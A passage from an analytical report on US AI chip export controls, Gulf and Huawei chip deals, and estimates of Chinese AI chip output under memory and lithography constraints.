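To get that status, a company had to accept American conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and human rights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), using the Emirati company G42 as an example, noted that an approved company's chips would not count towards the national limit. The rule therefore gave foreign companies a reason to adopt American standards. It was also meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries.

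Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the official complaint that it was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

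When BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, it dropped the controls on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so it favours American-owned data centres over chip sales to local companies.

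### The Gulf deals

After May 2025, the main limits on sales to friendly countries were older licence requirements, which had covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2023. The Trump administration used these requirements to negotiate country by country. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes the two agreements announced in May 2025. The Emirati agreement included the Abu Dhabi campus and a plan to let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement included more than $80 billion of AI investment between Saudi Arabia and the United States, through several company deals.

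If the 500,000 chips the Emirates could import each year were all B300s, they would have as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s. That is 34 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year national limit, and more than Epoch AI's count of all the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Washington has approved much smaller quantities. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). McGuire puts the planned Emirati sale at 35,000 GB300s, which use B300-class chips and are equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. G42 could have bought that many under the Diffusion Rule if it had won approved status. The policy change therefore affects what the Gulf states may buy in future much more than what they were approved to buy by the end of 2025.

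It is less clear how many chips have arrived. Adding up announcements would greatly overstate Gulf capacity, because chips allowed under an import ceiling may not have been ordered, and licensed chips may not have been delivered. Electricity provides a rough check. At the power per chip of CoreWeave's Norwegian site, 35,000 B300s need about 70 megawatts for computing equipment, and 500,000 need about one gigawatt. If a full year's quota has reportedly arrived, satellite images should therefore show about a gigawatt of new power and cooling equipment. If they don't, the chips are probably still on order, in storage or somewhere else.

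### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also wants to help American companies sell to more countries. Its American AI Exports Program selects groups of companies that offer joint packages and supports them in foreign markets. The program is also called American SI Exports, because the government now often writes "super intelligence" instead of AI. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office intended to be the main gateway for these exports.

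By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that they had too few staff. In November the department chose 33 consortia to receive priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Priority does not guarantee approval, and EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that any federal help is conditional.

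Companies could propose specific export deals only from 30 November, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian (2026). The programme has therefore had too little time to add much to American exports, and the Gulf deals should not count as its results. The number of deals will be a poor measure of success even later. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A better measure would be sales in countries where American companies had little reason to invest, or where a Chinese bidder was ahead.

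### Huawei's offers of Ascend chips abroad

Huawei has been trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025. No completed export was publicly known when it bid for an Egyptian government contract in August 2026, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The table lists the known attempts. The Latin American entry comes from *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), and the Malaysian one from *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

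| Market | Date | Chips | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | 2025 | About 2,000 of Huawei's second-best model | No completed sale |
| South Korea | 2025 | Ascend 950 series, no quantity given | Promotion at an event |
| Latin America | June 2026 | No quantity given | Under consideration at Huawei |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 1,408 Ascend 950s, plus 600 more 950s or older 910Bs | Bid submitted |
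| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910C, quantity unknown | No decision by 8 September |

If each is counted as half an H100, Egypt's 2,008 chips would equal about 1,000 H100s, or 300 B300s. That is less than 1% of the sale planned for the Emirates.

The US State Department responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by trying to put together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee reports that soon after President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre with Nvidia technology. Egypt could still buy from Huawei too. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 26 megawatts of fully equipped capacity, so the money may cover only a first phase. Even 26 megawatts would provide about 30 times as much computing power as Huawei offered.

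Malaysia could become the more important case. Its government is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project managed by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If it chooses them, it would be the first government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. The many press accounts of the plan rely on a single Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

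### Chinese clouds abroad

Chinese companies could also export computing power by running AI data centres abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all sell cloud services to foreign customers, but an ordinary cloud data centre may contain few AI chips or none, so the number of sites or countries is a poor measure of AI capacity. Public figures don't allow a confident estimate of the three companies' AI capacity abroad.

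McGuire's finding probably still holds, because the chips for such a cluster would be hard to obtain. Huawei had no confirmed Ascend exports by late August 2026, and American chips would need a licence, even for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Chinese companies do use large clusters of American chips abroad, but they rent them from other owners. The Egyptian and Malaysian projects would not contradict the finding either, since Huawei would be supplying chips for government projects rather than running its own cloud.

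The evidence is weaker for smaller or hidden clusters. BIS wrote in the Diffusion Rule that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and some of those chips may still be running outside China. McGuire warns that large sales of the H200 to China could give Chinese cloud companies enough chips to expand abroad. For now they have much less money to do so. He estimates that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio will reach nine by 2027.

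Chinese companies have made many agreements in the Gulf but supply little computing power there. Lee counts dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a public value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. The agreements are worth far less than the American deals in the region, so their number overstates how strong a competitor China is.

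### What buyers want

Huawei has no obvious advantage on price, since computing power at its Horinger site cost about two and a half times as much as at CoreWeave's Norwegian site. At those costs, Malaysia's $494 million would buy the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s with Huawei's chips or 16,000 with Nvidia's. Huawei could offer a discount to win its first foreign customers, but it would have to be very large.

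Other countries face uncertain supply from both China and the United States. In 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the better 910C. McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so a small country may have to wait behind the hyperscalers. Huawei's promise to finish the Egyptian project within 12 months may therefore have been as attractive as the chips.

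Buyers also worry that Washington could cut them off. Egan argues that the Diffusion Rule, even after its withdrawal, showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to limit their access, and she notes that even close allies have called for alternatives to American computing power. Malaysia has had particular reason to worry, since it faced a national cap in January 2025, learned in May that the cap would not apply, and came under a new licence requirement in November 2026. But choosing Huawei carries its own legal risk, because BIS has warned that using Ascend chips may break American law.

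Many governments want capacity of their own whatever the price. The Egyptian tender was for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), and few governments would put such work on a foreign company's cloud. Malaysia wants more control over national data. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said the country does not want merely to consume technology from abroad.

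Building at home does not always give a government that control. Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the investment in their dataset. A government can solve this by appointing a local operator, as Malaysia has, but it will still depend on a foreign company for chips, spare parts and software.

### Testing the backfill argument

Critics of export controls often argue that if America restricts a market, Huawei will take it. The restricted country would then get its computing power anyway, and American companies would lose the sale for nothing. This is the backfill argument, and it can be tested by comparing how much computing power America withholds with how much a rival supplies instead:

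backfill rate = computing power the rival supplies ÷ computing power withheld

A rate of 1 would mean the restriction had no effect on the buyer's computing power, while a rate near 0 would mean almost nothing replaced the American chips.

If Washington had refused to license the 35,000 GB300s for the Emirates and Huawei had made an offer the size of its Egyptian bid, the backfill rate would have been about 1,000 ÷ 119,000, or less than 1%. Replacing the whole order would have taken about 238,000 Ascend 950s, or 16% of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can produce. Replacing 500,000 B300s a year would take 3.4 million Ascend 950s, more than twice Huawei's expected 2026 output.

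The Gulf's recent history also counts against the argument. American licence requirements applied there from 2023, and Huawei approached buyers in the region in 2025, before Washington authorised the sales to G42 and Humain. The buyers were rich and wanted AI chips badly, but Huawei had only a couple of thousand to offer, and no sale followed. This test is imperfect because Gulf buyers had good reason to expect American chips if they waited, and buying from Huawei could have put those chips at risk. A permanent American refusal might have made them more willing to accept Chinese chips.

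The Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, two months before the new American licence requirement. An existing restriction therefore can't explain its interest, though fear of a future one might. According to Sizov, the government regards the choice as purely commercial. If it buys from Huawei now, the new requirement will look like the cause, even though the government's interest came first.

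Huawei can benefit from a first sale without replacing Nvidia. Egypt's order would take only about 0.1% of Huawei's yearly output, but it would show other governments that Huawei can deliver. Foreign engineers would also begin writing software for Ascend chips, which would make later orders easier to win. The United States therefore faces a commercial risk even while the backfill rate is close to zero, and that risk will grow if Huawei can make many more chips than Chinese customers need.

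## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

Neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish production figures for AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate them from what they know about the factories.

### The production model

The estimate follows a chip through production in six steps:

1. Wafer starts: how many wafers a month the foundry begins for AI chips.
2. Dies per wafer, which depends on the area of each die.
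3. Die yield.
4. Memory: how many HBM stacks are available, and how many each chip needs.
5. Packaging: how many chips the packaging plants can assemble, and what share of them work.
6. Computing power per chip, which converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

The scarcest input sets the total:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packages the plants can assemble)

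*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that in 2026 China could make enough logic dies for more than five million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, but only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. On those figures, HBM would limit Huawei to at most 300,000 finished chips, even if the supply of logic dies doubled.

The number of chips China can make in a year also depends on when the wafers are started. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. On that estimate, most wafers that SMIC starts after April 2026 will become chips in 2027. Published capacity figures also often describe the end of a year, so multiplying December's monthly capacity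 by 12 would give far too high a total for that year.

### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The yield formula, Y = exp(−D × A), needs a defect density, which foundries keep secret. But if an assessor knows the yield of one die, the formula gives the defect density, and with it the yield of any other die made on the same process. Epoch AI starts from a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of these dies work:

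D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per square centimetre

An 800-square-millimetre die made on the same process would then have a yield of exp(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.

Large dies also waste more of the wafer's edge. For a wafer of diameter *d*, a common approximation is

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The table applies both formulas to a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
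|---|---|---|---|
| 137 (phone chip) | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| 665 (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Both Ascend chips use two logic dies, so one wafer supplies about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. A 950 provides 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 0.8 for a 910C, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. McGuire took the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. That may be right, but Huawei would have had good reason to choose smaller dies even if SMIC's yields were as high as in this example.

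Actual yields could be higher than the formula predicts, because it ignores that designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. They could also be lower, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process called N+3, and new processes usually have more defects. Tom's Hardware gives a reported yield of 20% for the main chips of Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese rival. The formula gives the same yield for a die of about 620 square millimetres at 0.26 defects per square centimetre, so the example is plausible.

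### The foreign parts in Huawei's past output

Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended on foreign parts. Investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. TSMC had made about 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through the intermediary Sophgo in violation of export controls.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. The two years' chips together would need about two million logic dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei could therefore have made all of them with dies from TSMC. Its output is consistent both with Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC was making Ascend dies in large numbers by 2025 and with McGuire's suspicion that SMIC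 had made few or none.

Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in December 2024, after the United States announced its HBM controls but before exporters had to comply. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

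1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. Only 80% of packages worked, so making those chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same packaging yield.

HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left enough of the stock unused for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000. This estimate is very sensitive to Huawei's share of the original stock. If that share was 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stock would have been enough for only about 150,000 chips before counting smuggling, instead of 280,000.

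Past output is therefore a poor guide to how much Chinese factories can make. Huawei's output rose by about 60% in 2025 and may almost double in 2026, but part of that growth comes from using up parts it could buy only once. Epoch AI expects the HBM stock to run out in 2026.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI matches each of Huawei's chips to the kind of memory it can use. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies, but the 950PR uses slower memory and the 950DT uses HBM. The table also shows each group's computing power. The 910C's rating is calculated from Epoch AI's total.

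| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

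A third of Huawei's chips use foreign HBM, and they have 43% of the computing power. Huawei's total is just under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's total would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 2% of Nvidia's.

Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, based on a production target of 750,000 reported by Tom's Hardware. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a question, when an AI model processes the user's whole prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but can use slower memory, and the 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The model then generates the answer piece by piece, reading its weights from memory again and again, so a count in H100-equivalents overstates the chip's value for this second stage.

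The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory used to build HBM. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT produces about 200,000 wafers a month and is on track for 350,000 by the end of 2026, but only a small part of that goes into HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an AI chip. If CXMT's HBM production rises steadily, chips finished in 2026 can use only about 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 if CXMT had run at its December 2026 rate all year. Epoch AI says its two timing adjustments cut the estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

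HBM is also much harder to make than ordinary memory. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* identifies separate bottlenecks in the memory dies, the base die that routes their signals, and the packaging that joins them. Each added layer makes a stack less likely to work. If each layer had a 95% chance of being sound, only 66% of eight-layer stacks would work. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones, so it assumes that the 950DTs made in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes of memory rather than 144. The same total amount of memory would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte version.

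More recent reports suggest that 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), on the investor news site CFi.CN, cites a brokerage forecast that the 950DT will not be available in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 total would fall to about 1.2 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% of Nvidia's output.

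The estimate of 80,000 chips from newly smuggled memory is the least certain, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI starts from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It treats the excess as smuggling revenue, converts it to gigabytes of memory at $15 each, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information on another smuggling route, in which a chip design firm has HBM attached to deliberately weak processors. American rules classify such a package by its processor, so the firm can ship it to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers then carry it into mainland China, where workshops remove the memory, often damaging it. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, one of the more advanced kinds, had risen from several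 hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

The older price of $15 a gigabyte fits Epoch AI's assumption, since a typical stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes would cost $360 to $540. The new price is more than $100 a gigabyte. If the distributors' prices rose similarly, their 2026 revenue would represent much less memory than Epoch AI calculated. But Epoch AI's figures may leave out other smugglers, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

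### Estimates for 2025

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire reports the Commerce Department's figure alongside two scenarios of his own.

| Source | AI chips in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | Official statement in June 2025 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | High end of published estimates |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | Twice the median case |
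| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Supplies of dies and HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Estimate of Huawei's production |

The three figures near 800,000 do not independently confirm one another. McGuire chose his to show that Huawei would remain far behind even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI does its own modelling, but its work on Huawei draws on SemiAnalysis for HBM supplies, so an error in that data could affect both estimates.

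The estimates probably differ partly because the sources counted different things. A count of only the chips that China could make from its own parts would be much lower than a count of everything Huawei shipped, including chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. The Commerce Department's figure may have been closer to the first kind of count, though McGuire describes it only as the number of AI chips that China would make.

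People also confuse dies with chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, and adding the two figures would count most of the production twice. The report also says 600,000 is roughly double the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of what Patel and colleagues forecast.

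McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published an estimate of 805,000 for that year and rejected the 200,000 figure. The range McGuire quotes is close to their 2026 forecast for chips made with only Chinese HBM, so he may have attached it to the wrong year or used an earlier estimate.

Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion, which would be about $9,400 per chip if Huawei sold 800,000 and about $19,000 if it sold 400,000. The higher price is closer to the $20,000 that Epoch AI thought reasonable for a 950DT, which favours the lower count. But the 910B is a cheaper chip, and revenue would exclude chips that Huawei installed in its own data centres. The supplies of dies and HBM show that Huawei could have made 800,000 chips in 2025, but they are weaker evidence that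 it did.

### Whether memory or SMIC is the limit

Patel and colleagues argue that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips China can make. They point out that in 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for better lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Epoch AI also treats HBM as the main limit.

The chip analysis firm TechInsights was more doubtful about the foundry. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirmed that SMIC could make a phone processor on its N+3 process, but predicted that yields on much larger AI dies would be too low. Two months later, *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), also from TechInsights, concluded that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei took that approach with the 950.

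The share of SMIC's capacity that Huawei needs depends on yield and on how large that capacity is. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. The next table shows what SMIC would need to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, if 80% of packages work.

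| Die yield | Wafers needed per month | Share of 45,000 | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4,400 | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 15,600 | 35% | 78% |

With the higher yield, SMIC would have plenty of capacity left after making Huawei's chips. With the lower yield and the smaller capacity, Huawei would need most of SMIC's advanced production, leaving little for phone processors and other AI companies. Public evidence doesn't rule out either case.

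Claims about wafer capacity also need checking. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. Tom's Hardware reports the estimate as several million chips a year, which is more plausible.

What limits production may differ between products. A shortage of HBM can't directly limit the 950PR, which doesn't use it. Tom's Hardware expects demand to exceed the 750,000 950PRs planned. If Huawei can't make more, the limit must be logic dies, packaging or the slower memory that chip uses. For chips with HBM, there is stronger evidence that memory is the limit. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, and that it plans to use mainly Samsung and SK Hynix memory in its next flagship chip.

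Prices also point to a memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Four HBM3E stacks at the broker's price would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of the 950DT's price. Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay so much for HBM if they lacked the logic dies to go with it. But memory is scarce worldwide, so part of the price rise is unrelated to Chinese production.

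Packaging is harder to assess. Epoch AI considers it a Chinese strength, because foreign chip companies have long sent assembly work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists the advanced packaging that AI chips need as severely constrained, along with logic and HBM. Experience with ordinary packages doesn't guarantee good yields on packages that combine several large dies with HBM. If packaging or logic is scarcer than HBM, Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is an upper limit.

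Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that HBM would be scarce, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. They predicted that Huawei could not make even one million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the 750,000 950PRs lift the total above one million. Assessors therefore need to ask both how much of the scarcest part a company can get and whether it can redesign its product around the shortage.

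### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about three and a half times the 142,000 chips Goldman Sachs estimated it would make in 2025. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 process could sharply limit that growth.

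Baidu, Alibaba, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also design AI chips. Adding all their targets to Huawei's would overstate Chinese output, because several of them depend on the same foundry and memory makers. A better method is to estimate the total supply of wafers and HBM and then divide it among the companies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Cambricon could grow quickly by taking some of Huawei's share, but total Chinese output would hardly change.

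Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production of AI computing power. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents, all Chinese designers together make about 1.1 million, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. Even this percentage overstates China's position relative to the United States, because it leaves out AMD's chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

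The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling. The range depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and all Chinese designers imply a ratio of about 21.

Demand is well ahead of Chinese supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had sold all its 910Cs and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Customers would probably buy more if they could, so a production estimate should start from what factories can make.

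### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack. CloudMatrix can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly as many as 300 H100s. A rack of 72 B300s equals about 180 H100s in 8-bit performance, so Huawei's system has more rated computing power. But Tom's Hardware says it draws nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system.

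Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and will link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. A full SuperPoD would have eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Measured by 8-bit performance, it would be equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, or roughly 1,640 B300s.

That arrangement makes a SuperPoD's performance depend on which chips are exchanging data. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but traffic between distant chips shares connections that can become congested. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can communicate with the others at full speed. Huawei advertises a link speed for each chip, which shows how fast the chip can send data into the network but not how fast the data arrives. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the system as a whole.

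Large clusters can still work well for some tasks. Many recent AI models are made up of "experts", parts that each handle only some of the text. Engineers can spread these experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and computes less. The chips then exchange many small messages, so the maximum speed of each link matters less. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it to customers within hours of its release in April 2026.

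Training is a harder test. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but failed to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CFi.CN's brokerage source says several AI developers have confirmed that the 950DT can train very large models. A completed training run would be better evidence, especially since the source is advice to investors in Huawei's suppliers.

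Clusters can help Huawei get more out of its chips, but they don't increase the number it can make. McGuire calculates that even under his most aggressive production assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

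## How controls on chipmaking tools limit Chinese output

SMIC still makes AI chips, but controls on chipmaking tools force it to use a slower method that raises the cost of every wafer and limits how densely it can pack transistors.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

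pitch = 2 × k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best in mass production. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They also hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. That gives a pitch of 80 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print much finer lines in one exposure.

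SMIC needs lines much closer together than 80 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor from SMIC's N+3 process and found a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the lowest layer of wiring. SMIC probably makes this layer by quadruple patterning:

1. A DUV machine prints lines with a pitch of about 130 nanometres.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
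3. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each line, so the pitch is now 65 nanometres.
4. The factory repeats steps 2 and 3 on the walls, which brings the pitch to 32.5 nanometres.
5. Further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths.

Every pattern has to line up with the ones before it to within a few nanometres, so the factory also needs more inspection. Restrictions on etching, deposition and inspection machines therefore make it harder to work around the lack of EUV.

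Extra exposures also use up machine time:

wafers per month = exposures the machines can make per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a DUV machine can make 100,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 40. The machine can then process 2,500 wafers a month. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process, N+4, would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. If that raised the number of exposures per wafer to 50, the machine could process only 2,000 wafers a month. N+4 would fit about 22% more transistors into the same area, but the machine would process 20% fewer wafers, so it would print about 3% fewer transistors each month.

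Each step can also ruin dies. If each extra step ruined one die in a thousand, 100 extra steps would ruin about 10%. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* relays claims that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for similar processes and that its 7-nanometre yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If those prices were per wafer, a working die from SMIC would have cost more than four times as much. The claims come from anonymous sources. They also predate N+3, so the gap may be smaller now.

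According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes eight months to make, compared with three at TSMC. The estimate includes six months for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. A longer production time need not reduce monthly output if the factory starts the same number of wafers every month. But it slows improvements in yield, because SMIC's engineers have to wait about half a year to see how a change affects finished wafers. Wafers may spend some of the six months waiting for scarce machines.

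The next table compares transistor densities. The figures for N+4 and N+5, the process after it, are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates.

| Process | Uses EUV | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | Yes | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | No | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | No | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 | No | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | Yes | 224 |

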